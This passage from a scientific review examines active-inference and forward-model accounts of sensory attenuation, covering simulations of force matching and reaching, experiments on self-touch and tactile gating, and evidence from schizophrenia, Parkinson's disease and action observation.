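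The static formula agrees with the sweep, since equal precisions put the belief halfway between 0 and 1. Adams, Stephan and colleagues (2013), in *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis*, describe the same run and explain why the agent fails to move. They argue that it has to be more certain about the cause of the force than about the force itself, and at γ = 2 it is less certain. But this doesn't show that the senses outweighed the prior, because the estimate of the force draws on both and can be more certain than either alone. For instance, two sources with a precision of 4 each give a combined belief with a precision of 8.

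The sweep seems more reliable because it covers many values and shows a smooth trend. If so, a γ of 2 weakens the movement, and the agent becomes nearly immobile only at lower values. The model also has no sharp threshold that attenuation must pass before the agent can move.

Going from a half movement to a full one requires a large change in precision. If each unit of γ lowers the sensory log precision by about one unit at full force, then raising γ from 2 to 6 takes the prior from being as precise as the senses to being about 55 times as precise. The modellers chose these values, and the simulation gives no reason to expect a brain to use similar ones.

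Brown and colleagues connect the suppressed run with people's tendency to make mistakes in practised movements when they think about them. Athletes sometimes "choke" under pressure, and in one experiment, people performed a well-learned sequence of key presses worse when they attended to it. On this account, attention raises the precision of the sensations, so the evidence that the body is not moving overrides the intention to move. But people who attend to a skill may also start to control each step deliberately, which could disrupt a practised routine under almost any theory of movement.

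### Why the agent's own force seems weaker

Attenuation makes the agent less sure of what it feels while it acts. Brown and colleagues use this uncertainty to explain the force-matching illusion. When people try to reproduce a force by pressing on themselves, they usually press too hard, as if their own force felt weaker than the same force from outside.

In the simulation, the agent first pressed on itself and then received an outside force of the same size. Its best estimates of the two forces were similar, but it was much less certain about its own. Brown and colleagues assumed that the agent reports the lower 90% confidence bound of a force, which the true force very probably exceeds, instead of its best estimate. This bound falls further below the best estimate when the agent is less certain, so the agent reports its own force as weaker than the outside one.

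They then set the outside force to the value the agent would report for its own force. The agent's force was now clearly larger than the supposedly matching outside force. The same gap appeared when they varied the intended force from half to twice its usual size, and they describe the resulting curve as remarkably similar to the human data.

Much of this result comes from the assumption about reporting. As a made-up example, suppose the agent estimates both forces at 1 newton, with a standard deviation of 0.3 newtons for its own force and 0.1 newtons for the outside one. The next table compares what it would report under different reporting rules.

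| What the agent reports | Its own force | The outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1.00 N | 1.00 N |
| Lower end of an 80% interval | 0.62 N | 0.87 N |
| Lower end of a 90% interval | 0.51 N | 0.84 N |
| Upper end of a 90% interval | 1.49 N | 1.16 N |

If the agent reported its best estimate, there would be no illusion, and if it reported the upper end of the interval, its own force would seem stronger than the outside one. Attenuation makes the agent more uncertain about its own force, but it is reporting the lower bound that makes this force seem weaker, and the choice of 90% partly determines how much weaker.

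This agent expects to press, so when it gives its senses less weight, its best estimate moves towards the full intended force. If it expected no force, less precise evidence would reduce the estimate instead.

The matching step also exaggerates the effect slightly. Brown and colleagues applied the cautious rule to the agent's own force and used the result as the actual outside force. If the agent judged the outside force by the same rule, then with the numbers in the table, an outside force of about 0.67 newtons, not 0.51, would be needed to match its own.

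Some independent evidence supports a link between uncertainty and perceived intensity. Background noise makes a tone seem quieter, and attention, which the theory treats as added precision, can make a visual pattern seem higher in contrast. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that few experiments have tested this link directly. Noise is also an imperfect test because it adds a competing sound as well as uncertainty.

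The assumption leads to a prediction that could be wrong. A lower bound makes sense for qualities that come in amounts, such as loudness or pressure. Pitch goes up or down without becoming more or less intense, so a tone that people produce themselves might sound quieter but shouldn't sound lower.

### Moving without attenuation

An agent could also protect its intention by holding it with more confidence. Brown and colleagues tested this by reducing the attenuation and raising the log precision of the agent's beliefs about forces and their causes by four units, which makes those beliefs about 55 times as precise. They wanted to simulate people with schizophrenia, who tend to match forces more accurately than other people.

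The agent moved again, because its intention was now too firm for the evidence to overturn. The force-matching illusion also disappeared, because the agent was now nearly as certain about its own force as about an outside one, so even the cautious lower bound was close to the true value.

However, as the agent pressed its finger against its hand, it also wrongly inferred that something was pushing the hand back against the finger. This happened because the reflexes work only while the felt force is lower than the predicted one. Suppose the agent predicts a force of 1 and feels 0.95. It holds its intention too firmly to conclude that it is pressing less hard. But touch registers the sum of the agent's own force and any outside force, so an outside force of −0.05 would explain the difference.

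With normal attenuation, the agent can treat such a shortfall as noise. If the sensory log precision is 2, the standard deviation is about 0.37, and an error of 0.05 is trivial. At a log precision of 6, the standard deviation is about 0.05, so the same error is as large as a typical fluctuation. The error lasts as long as the movement, so the agent needs an explanation for it.

The agent moved without attenuation in this run, so movement as such doesn't require it. The intention needs enough precision relative to the senses, and the brain could achieve that by strengthening the intention or by discounting the sensory evidence. The argument for discounting the evidence is that it lets the agent move without wrongly inferring that an outside force opposes it. That seems a better argument for attenuation than necessity, although it rests on one small model in which an outside force is the only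 other explanation available.

The comparison with schizophrenia is looser. A key symptom is the belief that other people control one's actions, as Brown and colleagues note. The simulated agent instead attributes the pressing to itself and falsely believes that someone else is resisting. Brown and colleagues find it tempting to link this imagined opponent to paranoia but admit that this overstretches the argument. They also added the compensation by hand, by raising the higher-level precision, and only speculate that extra dopamine activity might do the same in a brain.

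They also suggest two reasons why a patient might be unable to move. In catatonia, a state in which people may hold one posture for a long time, attenuation may have failed. In Parkinson's disease, attenuation may be intact but the intention too weak.

Immobility alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the belief depends only on the ratio of the two precisions. In the example of the arm, a prior precision of 4 and a sensory precision of 16 gave a belief of 0.2, but so would precisions of 0.25 and 1. The precision of the resulting belief is 20 in the first case and 1.25 in the second, so we would need to measure how confident patients are about what their bodies are doing. Some evidence already goes against the proposal about Parkinson's disease. Limanowski and colleagues cite studies in which patients who were off their medication showed little or no attenuation of the brain's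 early response to a nerve stimulus.

### A vehicle that steers towards light

Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, found a similar failure to move in a much simpler agent. They simulated a round vehicle with two wheels, two light sensors, and two wheel-speed sensors. Its generative model contains only an expectation that each wheel turns at a speed matching the brightness on the opposite side, with no map and no goal of reaching the light. When the light is on the left, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, towards the light.

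For each wheel, the belief about its speed and the action that drives it change according to

$$\dot\mu_m = -k\left[\pi_z(\mu_m-\rho_m)+\pi_w(\mu_m-\mu_l)\right], \qquad \dot a = -k\,\pi_z(\rho_m-\mu_m).$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the believed wheel speed, $\rho_m$ the measured speed, and $\mu_l$ the believed brightness on the opposite side. The precision of the wheel-speed sensor is $\pi_z$, the precision of the expectation linking speed to brightness is $\pi_w$, and $k$ sets how fast everything changes.

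The vehicle drove to the light when $\pi_z$ was much lower than $\pi_w$. The believed speed then followed the brightness, and the motors followed the believed speed. When Baltieri and Buckley raised $\pi_z$ and lowered $\pi_w$, the believed speed followed the measured speed instead. The measured speed was near zero, so the motors had almost no error to correct and the vehicle stayed still. They report that when the two precisions were closer together, the vehicle could move a little. In each condition they ran ten vehicles from random starting positions and varied the precisions slightly, so the result doesn't depend on exact values.

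Baltieri and Buckley take this as evidence that an agent has to lower its proprioceptive precision to move. But they changed both precisions at once, and their equations suggest that lowering $\pi_w$ was what stopped the vehicle. In these equations, the wheel always reaches the expected speed eventually if the light is steady. Raising $\pi_z$ alone gets it there sooner, because $\pi_z$ also multiplies the action. But a small $\pi_w$ limits how fast the wheel can respond, however high $\pi_z$ is. A vehicle with a very weak expectation therefore speeds up so slowly that it hardly moves within a short simulation.

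For the same reason, a very low $\pi_z$ should make the motors sluggish in the successful run. Baltieri and Buckley avoid this by treating the reflexes as effectively instantaneous. As with the arm, attenuation helps their vehicle only because something else keeps the reflexes strong.

### Simulated lesions

A later model gives a more direct reason to doubt that precise senses prevent movement. In *The computational neurology of movement under active inference*, Parr, Limanowski and colleagues (2021) simulated two neurological tests. In one, a tap on the biceps tendon makes the elbow jerk. The other resembles the test in which a patient touches their own nose and then the doctor's moving finger. For this one, the simulated arm had to reach whichever of three targets was highlighted, and the highlighted target changed from time to time.

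The model has three levels. The highest tracks the highlighted target, the middle one plans a series of points for the hand to pass through, and the lowest turns each point into continuous predictions of what the joints will feel. As in the earlier reaching simulation, the arm moves because the model predicts a pull on the hand towards the next point. Parr and colleagues then altered one precision-related setting at a time and compared the results with known disorders.

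| Change to the model | Effect on reaching | Disorder it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory precision too high | None, although the tendon reflex becomes larger and faster | Damage to the pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord |
| Sensory fluctuations assumed to be too smooth | The hand overshoots each target and swings back and forth | Damage to the cerebellum |
| Too little confidence in plans | Small, slow movements that stay near the start or drift to the middle | Parkinson's disease |
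| Weak link between the two planning levels | The hand reaches each target but responds late when the target changes | Damage to the frontal lobes |

Excessive sensory precision left reaching unimpaired and exaggerated the reflex, whereas Brown and colleagues' account predicts that it should weaken or prevent reaching. Low confidence in plans left the arm nearly immobile. The arm reliably reached each point the model selected, but the model did not converge on a target and selected points near the start or between all the options.

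In their review, Limanowski and colleagues state that movement requires attenuation and that a failure of attenuation can explain a failure to move. They later report "relatively normal movement" when the simulated sensory precision was too high, but they do not explain how both can be true.

The models differ in ways that could account for the conflict. In Brown and colleagues' simulation, the intention is a single brief pulse, so the evidence that the arm is still only has to suppress it for a short time. In the model by Parr and colleagues, the planning levels keep supplying new points until the hand arrives. Parr and colleagues also treat sensory precision as the gain of the spinal reflex, so raising it strengthens both the drive to the muscles and the evidence that the arm is still. The calculations for the arm and the vehicle also suggest that precise senses need not stop a movement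 when the intention lasts and the reflexes share the sensory precision. It is also possible that Parr and colleagues didn't raise the precision far enough.

Parr and colleagues defend their result by noting that patients with damage to the pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord have brisk reflexes but keep much of their coordination. Some have trouble with more complex actions such as grasping, which the simulated task was too simple to reveal. Stiff-person syndrome supports the idea that brisk reflexes reflect excessive gain. In this autoimmune disease, the body attacks an enzyme that makes an inhibitory transmitter in the spinal cord, and patients have brisk reflexes even though the pathway from the cortex is intact. This evidence concerns reflex gain and doesn't show what would happen to someone whose ascending gain alone stayed high.

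*Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle* (2021) describes a simulated network that developed attenuation through training, without an equation that guaranteed it. When the modellers lowered a setting called the meta-prior in the network's sensory areas, attenuation didn't develop properly, even though the network's prediction errors and free energy on its training data were smaller than before. An agent can evidently become good at minimising free energy without learning to attenuate, so the general theory doesn't guarantee that brains do it.

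The same paper objects that the precision account conflates attenuation of self-produced sensations with sensory gating, a broader suppression of sensation during movement. In the model by Brown and colleagues, precision falls for a whole sensory channel while the agent moves, whatever the source of the signal. Someone pressing with a finger should therefore also find it harder to feel another person's light tap on that finger.

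## What experiments on self-produced sensations show

People find it harder to feel a light tap on a limb while they are moving it, an effect called tactile gating. They also feel a touch less strongly when they produce it themselves, even if the hand that receives it is still. This second effect, perceptual attenuation, is the one Brown and colleagues simulated. Active inference attributes both effects to a single cause, precision attenuation. Experiments that measure them side by side suggest that they have different causes, although researchers have often treated them as one effect.

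### Tickling and force matching

People can hardly tickle themselves, which is a familiar example of perceptual attenuation. In the late 1990s, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Daniel Wolpert and Chris Frith found that people rate a touch as less ticklish, less intense and less pleasant when they produce it themselves. Brown and colleagues note that self-tickling is more effective with the eyes closed. *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive* (Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert, 2006) describes brain scans in which a touch on the left hand activated the secondary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, less strongly when participants produced it with their right hand. Activity in part of the cerebellum also fell.

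Force matching, which Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues described in 2003, is a more exact measure than ratings of ticklishness. A motor presses a lever onto the participant's left index finger. The participant then tries to reproduce the force, either by pressing on the lever with the right index finger or by moving a slider or joystick that controls the motor. Healthy people press too hard with the finger but come close to the right force with the slider or joystick. They try to match the same remembered force both times, so faulty memory can't explain the difference.

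In *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025) used this difference to estimate how much weaker a force feels when people press directly. They combined new data with data from earlier studies, including Shergill and colleagues' 2005 comparison of people with and without schizophrenia.

| Participants | Number | How much weaker the direct force felt |
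|---|---|---|
| Adults with a mean age of 28 | 121 | 38% |
| Younger adults in an ageing study | 79 | 31% |
| Middle-aged adults in the same study | 131 | 42% |
| Older adults in the same study | 108 | 49% |
| Healthy controls in the schizophrenia study | 19 | 41% |
| People with schizophrenia | 19 | 27% |

*Ageing increases reliance on sensorimotor prediction* (2016), the original report of the ageing study, found the effect in 98% of adults aged 18 to 88.

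Valè and colleagues also asked whether the brain subtracts a fixed amount from a self-produced force or reduces it in proportion. Suppose someone matches a weak force with 1 newton using the slider and 1.6 newtons using the finger. If the brain subtracts a fixed amount, a force that takes 3 newtons with the slider should take 3.6 with the finger. If it divides by a fixed factor, the same force should take 4.8 with the finger. Division fitted the data better in every group, though only barely in the patients.

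Their model's fit alone doesn't show that the brain predicts the size of the force quite precisely, though they take it as a sign that it does. The model divides every self-produced force by the same average factor, and a brain that only turned down the gain on touch would do the same.

Another of their results distinguishes the two accounts slightly better. People's matching forces varied more from trial to trial when they pressed directly, even at the same average force. Valè and colleagues had predicted this, because a noisy prediction should add its own noise to the sensation. Brown and colleagues' account allows the extra variation but doesn't require it, since an agent can be less certain about a force without its estimates varying more.

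### Subtracting a prediction or trusting the senses less

In the standard account of motor control, the forward model also explains perceptual attenuation. The brain subtracts some or all of the predicted touch from the incoming signal. Touches from outside then stand out, which is useful because they are more likely to need a response.

In Brown and colleagues' account, the force seems weaker only because people report a cautious lower bound, not because the brain removes anything. Valè and colleagues say this assumption about reporting seems ad hoc and conflicts with the wider literature on perception, including Bayesian models.

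Brown and colleagues raise two objections to the forward model. In predictive processing, a prediction error corrects the percept but isn't the percept itself, so it is unclear why a small error should feel like a weak force. They also point out that people feel external touches less during movement and up to 400 ms before it, although no forward model could have predicted those touches from the motor command.

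The objection about prediction errors doesn't apply to every version of the theory. In Valè and colleagues' model, for instance, the prediction scales the sensation down, and the person perceives what is left. The objection about outside touches is serious only if gating and perceptual attenuation are the same effect. Experimenters can set up several situations in which the two accounts differ.

| Situation | If the brain removes a predicted touch | If the brain trusts touch less in order to move |
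|---|---|---|
| An outside touch on the moving limb | Full strength | Weaker or less precise |
| A touch that follows a passive movement | Full strength, because there is no efference copy | Full strength, because there is no intention to protect |
| A self-produced touch that arrives late | Full strength until the brain learns the delay | Weaker for as long as the movement lasts |
| A self-produced touch on a still hand | Weaker | Weaker only if the brain also distrusts the still hand |

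Results from the force-matching task are hard to explain by a general loss of trust in touch during voluntary movement. People also move voluntarily when they use a slider to produce force on their other hand, yet that force feels roughly normal. This may be because a slider takes less effort. Valè and colleagues tested this explanation with earlier data from 16 people who pressed on a sensor while a motor passed on half, all or twice the force to the other finger. To produce the same force, people had to press up to four times as hard in one condition as in another. The estimated attenuation was 15–17% in all three conditions. Attenuation therefore seems to depend on the touch people expect to receive, and hardly at all on how hard they press.

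### When the fingers fail to meet

Bays and colleagues tested whether attenuation depends on prediction. The brain might instead work out afterwards that a touch was self-produced, for example because the person felt something in both fingers at the same moment.

Ten participants judged which of two taps on the left index finger was harder. They triggered the first by tapping with their right index finger on a sensor just above the left one, which felt much like tapping the left finger through a solid object. On one trial in six, the experimenters secretly moved the sensor away, so the right finger hit nothing, and a motor delivered the tap when the finger passed the point where it would have hit the sensor. On another trial in six, the finger hit the sensor but the tap came half a second late.

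The tap felt 0.71 times as strong as it was when the fingers met as expected, 0.73 times when they unexpectedly missed, and 0.95 times when the tap was late. Ten other participants made the same movements but never touched the sensor. For them, an immediate tap felt about as strong as a delayed one.

Both groups moved the right hand in the same way and felt a tap on the left hand at the same point in the movement, but only the people who expected contact felt the tap as weaker. This is easier to explain with a forward model that has learned what contact feels like than with a general drop in the precision of touch, which should have affected both groups.

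Brown and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against the forward model, because the tap still feels weak even though the missed contact creates a large prediction error. But that error arises at the right finger, which should have felt the sensor and felt nothing. The prediction for the left finger, which receives the tap, was correct.

*Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch* (Job and Kilteni, 2023) repeated the test with 30 people and a preregistered analysis. A 2-newton tap again felt weaker when the fingers unexpectedly missed, although the effect was about a third smaller than when they met. Bays and colleagues had found no such difference, but with a group of ten they could easily have failed to detect one of that size. A reviewer of the 2023 paper suggested that the surprise of missing the sensor might distract people from the tap. Distraction could explain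 some of the weakening on those trials, but not the weakening when the fingers met.

Attenuation also depends closely on when the touch is expected. A delay of 100 ms between the movement and the touch reduces it substantially, but people can learn a new delay. Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019), in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, repeatedly exposed people to a constant delay. Afterwards, the delayed touch felt weaker and less ticklish, and an immediate touch felt more ticklish. If the brain lowered the precision of touch throughout a movement, there would be no delay to learn. Active inference could explain the result if the brain lowered precision only around the expected moment of touch, but the brain would then need the same detailed prediction as in the forward model.

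### Active, passive and imagined movement

If expecting contact is enough to cause attenuation, it should also occur when something else moves the hand. Kilteni, Engeler and Ehrsson (2020) tested this with 30 people in *Efference Copy Is Necessary for the Attenuation of Self-Generated Touch*. In one condition, participants used their right index finger to tap a sensor above the left one. In another, the right finger rested on a small platform, which dropped away so that the finger fell onto the sensor. In a third, neither hand moved. In all three conditions, the left finger received a 2-newton tap.

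The tap felt weaker only when participants moved the finger themselves. After a passive fall, it felt as strong as it did with no movement. The finger pressed the sensor less hard when it fell passively, which could have explained the difference, but participants whose fingers landed harder didn't feel weaker taps. Recordings from a hand muscle confirmed that participants stayed almost completely relaxed during the passive fall.

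Kilteni and colleagues conclude that attenuation requires an efference copy, but they show only that it requires something that accompanies voluntary movement and is missing when a finger simply falls. In active inference, that could be the proprioceptive prediction the brain sends to the muscles, so the result doesn't favour either account. It does rule out the simpler idea that any foreseeable contact between two parts of the body is enough to cause attenuation.

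Imagined movement distinguishes the two accounts a little better. *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* reports that touch also feels weaker when people only imagine making the movement that would cause it. A forward model could produce this effect from a command that the brain prepares but doesn't send. In Brown and colleagues' account, if the brain gives sensory input less weight while someone only imagines a movement, something else must keep the hand still, perhaps a lower reflex gain.

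Some evidence suggests that attenuation may not need a motor command. Pyasik, Ronga and colleagues (2021), in *I'm a believer*, found that illusory self-touch weakened sensations and changed the brain's response much as real self-touch did. If the illusion involved no motor command, this finding would count against the claim that attenuation requires an efference copy. Attenuation might then depend on the belief that one's own hand is doing the touching.

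### A touch on a moving arm

Experiments on tactile gating usually apply external touches to a moving limb, while experiments on self-touch usually apply touches to a still hand. Kilteni and Ehrsson (2022) combined the two designs in *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena*. All 24 participants judged taps on the left index finger while the left arm was either still or sliding forwards at about 20 cm per second. Either a machine triggered the tap or participants triggered it with the right hand.

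For each condition, this measured how strong the tap felt and the discrimination threshold, which is roughly how different two forces have to be before someone can reliably tell them apart. A higher threshold means less precise perception.

| Change | How strong a 2-newton tap felt | Discrimination threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the tap with the other hand | Weaker by 0.16–0.33 N | No detectable change |
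| Moving the arm that received the tap | Weaker by 0.01–0.14 N | Higher by 0.02–0.09 N |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the second row is for taps from the machine.) When both changes were present, their effects simply added up. People whose self-produced taps felt especially weak didn't lose the most precision when the arm moved.

Kilteni and Ehrsson argue that active inference may explain gating, where precision falls, but not perceptual attenuation, where it doesn't. The unchanged threshold is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because how much the brain trusts a signal is different from how noisy the signal is. Suppose the signal from a tap varies by 0.3 newtons between trials, and the brain gives half the weight to the signal and half to a fixed expectation. Its estimates then vary by only 0.15 newtons. Less trust in touch could therefore leave the threshold unchanged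 or even lower it. The cautious reporting in Brown and colleagues' model wouldn't raise the threshold either, because it lowers every estimate by a similar amount.

Other experiments show that the threshold can also change without attenuation. In the study of falling fingers, moving the right hand seemed to make judgements about the left slightly less precise, whether the movement was active or passive. The evidence was weak, but Job and Kilteni also found higher thresholds during self-touch in two of their three experiments. If this loss of precision is real, it can't explain why self-touch feels weak, because the passive movement didn't make the tap feel weaker.

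Kilteni and Ehrsson's other argument seems much stronger. The brain may need to discount evidence that the right hand is still in order to move it, but it has no such reason to discount touch on the left hand, which isn't going to move. They also cite an experiment in which people pressed their right index finger on their left while the left received an electrical pulse. The pulse felt as strong as usual, whereas Brown and colleagues' model implies that it should have felt weaker too. A defender could reply that the brain discounts only the part of the signal it expects, but this would make the theory almost indistinguishable from a forward model.

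Gating doesn't fit active inference perfectly either, because it also occurs when someone else moves the limb, and there is then no intention to move that needs protecting. One explanation is that sensations from the muscles, joints and skin of the moving limb mask the touch. These sensations can also mask a touch that came shortly before them, which could explain some of the gating that occurs before movement starts.

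Masking by the movement itself can't explain all of sensory gating. *Mere Expectation to Move Causes Attenuation of Sensory Signals* describes an experiment in which researchers artificially delayed the output of the motor cortex. Touch felt weaker when participants intended to move, not when the delayed movement occurred. It also felt weaker for a short time after a signal to cancel a movement, when there was no movement to mask it. This part of gating begins before the final motor command leaves the brain, and it is the best perceptual evidence for the kind of attenuation that active inference requires.

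### Whether action sharpens touch

Clare Press, Peter Kok and Daniel Yon have challenged the idea that the brain dampens what it predicts. They argue that predictions should strengthen expected signals, because expectations are usually right and help the brain make sense of noisy input. For example, people more readily report seeing likely events. If predictions from action work in the same way, a self-produced touch should feel stronger.

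Thomas and colleagues reported this effect in 2022. When a movement of one hand triggered a touch on the other without the hands meeting, the touch felt stronger than in a comparison condition. Supporters of this view attribute the usual weakening to both hands feeling something at the same time.

Job and Kilteni think the result came from the comparison condition, in which participants prepared to move but then received a signal not to. They repeated the experiment with 30 people and added a condition in which participants rested. Touch felt 0.05–0.13 newtons weaker after a cancelled movement than at rest, but about the same at rest as when people moved without making contact. The movement seemed to strengthen touch only because the cancelled movement had weakened it. In an earlier experiment with 30 other people, moving without contact had also made no difference compared with rest.

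The missed-contact experiments are evidence against the other half of the argument, since touch felt weaker even when the active finger felt nothing. The case for strengthening therefore looks weak for touch between the hands. Predictions may still sharpen perception in other settings, because most of the evidence that they do comes from outside the study of action. Konstantina Kilteni worked on most of the recent self-touch experiments described here, so it would help if another laboratory repeated the comparison with cancelled movements.

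Results for hearing are less consistent. *Perceived Loudness of Self-Generated Sounds Is Differentially Modified by Expected Sound Intensity* cites some studies in which people responded less to sounds they had produced and others in which they responded more. *Cultural Differences in Perceiving Sounds Generated by Others* found no reliable effect of self-production on perceived loudness. A self-produced tone of 74 decibels seemed 0.1 decibels softer to Chinese participants and 0.01 decibels louder to British ones. Earlier studies had found reductions of 0.2 and 0.4 decibels, which are small enough that a study could fail to detect them.

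### The brain's response to touch

A touch or a mild electric shock to a nerve produces a brief brain response, called an evoked potential, that scalp electrodes can record. This response shrinks before and during movement. In monkeys, signals from the skin are already weaker in the spinal cord, before they reach the cortex. Brown and colleagues' theory requires roughly this kind of change. Palmer (2018), in *An investigation into the causal relationship between sensory attenuation and motor initiation*, investigated their hypothesis that the brain has to reduce incoming signals before a movement can start.

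But these smaller responses may have little to do with why a self-produced force feels weak. Palmer, Davare and Kilner (2016), in *Physiological and Perceptual Sensory Attenuation Have Different Underlying Neurophysiological Correlates*, measured both effects in one experiment by stimulating a nerve in the arm while people matched forces. The two effects were associated with different patterns of brain activity. People who showed more perceptual attenuation had less gamma activity, a fast rhythm, over the sensorimotor cortex. Palmer and colleagues suggest that gamma activity reflects prediction error, so a force would feel weaker when it produces less error. This is close to the forward-model account that Brown and colleagues criticise.

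In *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch*, Job, Andersen and colleagues (2026) studied the response to self-touch itself, rather than to an outside stimulus such as an electric shock to a nerve. They recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces while 24 participants pressed a lever with the right index finger and felt a puff of pressure on the left. The lever was either directly above the left finger or 25 cm to one side. The movement, timing and touch were the same in both arrangements, but only the first resembled touching one's own finger.

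About 50 ms after the touch, the response in the primary somatosensory cortex was smaller when the hands were aligned. In a separate test, the touch also felt weaker in that arrangement. People's thresholds didn't change. Even before the touch arrived, signals from the cerebellum seemed to influence the somatosensory cortex more strongly when the hands were aligned.

A forward model in the cerebellum should produce such a signal. In active inference, the generative model also predicts touch in advance, so an early signal doesn't settle which account is right. A general drop in precision can't easily explain why the position of the lever matters when the movement is the same. The evidence for the early signals is weaker than that for the smaller response. One of the differences before the touch only just reached statistical significance. Another measure of the link between the two areas differed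 partly because the link weakened when the hands were misaligned.

Researchers also disagree about when the response to touch begins to shrink. *The Neural Signatures of Tactile Attenuation and Uncertainty During Movement*, a conference abstract from 2026, reports no reduction at about 50 ms but clear reductions at about 80 and 100 ms. It also finds separate patterns of brain activity for how strong a touch feels and how precisely people judge it, which fits the behavioural results. In hearing, brain responses and perception don't match well either. According to *The auditory brain in action*, the brain reliably responds less to self-produced tones, but studies of how loud they sound give mixed results. In *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation*, Giannini, Nierhaus and colleagues (2025) say it is still unclear whether a smaller brain response reflects a weaker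 sensation.

### Ageing and illness

Older people's senses are less precise, so under either account they might rely more on prediction. The force-matching data in the first table show this trend, and the original study found that attenuation rose in proportion to the loss of sensitivity. Valè and colleagues found the trend even after allowing for older people's poorer memory for forces. But a later preregistered study, *Aging exerts a limited influence on the perception of self-generated and externally generated touch*, asked people to compare taps instead of reproducing a force, and found that age had only a limited effect. The effect of age may therefore depend on the task.

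Schizophrenia is the main clinical test of Brown and colleagues' account, because their simulated agent matched forces accurately when attenuation failed. The patients in Shergill's study showed less attenuation than the controls, which made their matches more accurate, so inattention or general impairment is unlikely to explain the difference. But the groups were small, and Valè and colleagues' estimate of the difference ranges from almost nothing to a very large effect.

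Movement problems could also contribute. *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control* (Joseph, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that some people with psychosis make involuntary movements even if they have never taken antipsychotic drugs. The pooled estimate is 7%, although the underlying studies have serious limitations. The drugs can themselves cause stiffness and slowness. Any of these problems might change how hard someone presses with a finger without changing how the force feels.

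Even if the difference is perceptual, both theories can explain it. A faulty forward model would remove less of the sensation, and a brain that kept relying on its senses would be less uncertain about it. A better test is whether people with less attenuation perceive touch more precisely, as Brown and colleagues' account suggests. Job and colleagues cite a 2022 study of schizotypy, a set of personality traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia. People with more of the traits resembling hallucinations and delusions attenuated self-touch less, but they also perceived touch less precisely. This doesn't fit the account well, though a discrimination threshold is again an imperfect measure of how much the brain relies on a signal.

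Brown and colleagues also cite a study in which healthy people with more delusional beliefs showed less attenuation. The study of Chinese and British participants found a correlation between delusional thinking and the attenuation of self-produced tones, even though the average attenuation was close to zero. The researchers think that real differences between people can remain when the average shifts. That's possible, but the correlation would be more convincing if the participants had shown attenuation on average.

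In Parkinson's disease, most of the relevant evidence concerns gating. Limanowski and colleagues cite weak gating in unmedicated patients, which fits the idea that a brain has trouble starting to move if it doesn't reduce the weight it gives to sensory input. But the weak gating could also result from the movement problem. Gating is stronger during fast movements, so people who move slowly should show less of it. Comparing patients and controls before movement begins, or at matched speeds, would help separate cause from effect. *Sensory Attenuation in Sport and Rehabilitation* also points out that the electrical and behavioural measures don't always agree, so researchers can't assume that these patients would show the same loss in force matching.

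People with functional movement disorders have symptoms such as tremor or weakness that feel involuntary but don't come from damage to the nervous system. Palmer and colleagues list these disorders among those in which attenuation may be impaired. Reduced attenuation could help explain why a tremor feels outside the person's control, since the sensations it causes would feel more like those of an outside force. It is less clear why the tremor happens. Simulations by Brown and colleagues suggest that lost attenuation could explain weakness on its own, and tremor when combined with unusually strong predictions. To test this, researchers would have to measure the strength of those predictions separately, which force matching doesn't do.

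## How another person's movement can be predicted without being performed

An actor needs the predicted movement to happen. An observer who predicts it with the same generative model needs it not to happen.

In *The many faces of precision*, Clark (2013) suggests that an animal with a good model of its own actions could plan by running the model without moving and comparing what different actions would lead to. But if predictions drive the muscles, Clark writes, then thinking of a path for the arm is "the way to bring that trajectory about". Shipp and colleagues raise the same problem about watching others, asking "why is an observed action not … automatically mimicked?" They make an exception for young infants, who sometimes show echopraxia, the involuntary copying of other people's movements.

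According to both papers, the brain turns down the weight on proprioceptive prediction errors, so the prediction of how the arm will feel no longer moves it. The rest of the model keeps working. In Clark's example, the brain enters a state that roughly means "I reach for the cup" and predicts what would follow, but the arm stays still. When someone else is reaching, visual prediction errors guide the model to the best guess about what that person intends.

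### One model that writes and watches

In 2011, Friston and his co-workers simulated an agent that does both jobs with one model. The agent has a two-jointed arm, and its generative model contains six states that become active in a repeating sequence. Each state corresponds to a place that attracts the agent's finger, so the agent expects its finger to be drawn from place to place. From this expectation, the model predicts both how the joints will feel and where the elbow and fingertip will appear. Forces at the joints then remove the proprioceptive errors, and the finger follows the expected path. The path looks like a row of handwritten letters, such as "j" and "a", when it is plotted as if paper were sliding underneath.

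To simulate watching, the modellers used outside forces to replay the movement the agent had made. They left visual precision high and made proprioceptive precision very low. Friston and Parr describe the agent in this condition as having only visual signals, as if it were watching someone else. The agent no longer pushed on the joints, but its six states still cycled because visual errors kept them in step with the movement.

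One of the six states became active during down-strokes but not up-strokes, both when the agent wrote and when it watched. Its activity came slightly later during watching. Some delay makes sense, because the state precedes the movement it causes, but an observer has to infer the state from the movement. *Predictions not commands* concludes that the same neurons could prescribe a person's own action in one context and represent someone else's in another.

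The simulation shows that this is possible in principle, with settings that the modellers chose. It also avoids some of the difficulty of watching another person, because the agent watched a replay of its own movement and could use its usual visual predictions. The arm of a friend across the table is a different length, is seen from a different angle, and moves towards the observer when the observer's own arm would move away. Clark cites an experiment by Ogata and colleagues in which one robot learned to translate another robot's actions into its own model and then imitated them. A machine can therefore learn the translation, but that robot was supposed to imitate, so it didn't have to suppress its own movement.

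People watching a friend wave can easily notice a nudge to their own elbow or lift a glass. They should be unable to do either if the brain lowers the precision of proprioception this far, because they could then neither correct their beliefs about their own arm nor use it for anything else. The brain would have to lower the precision less, or only for some signals.

### A circuit with separate signals for content and confidence

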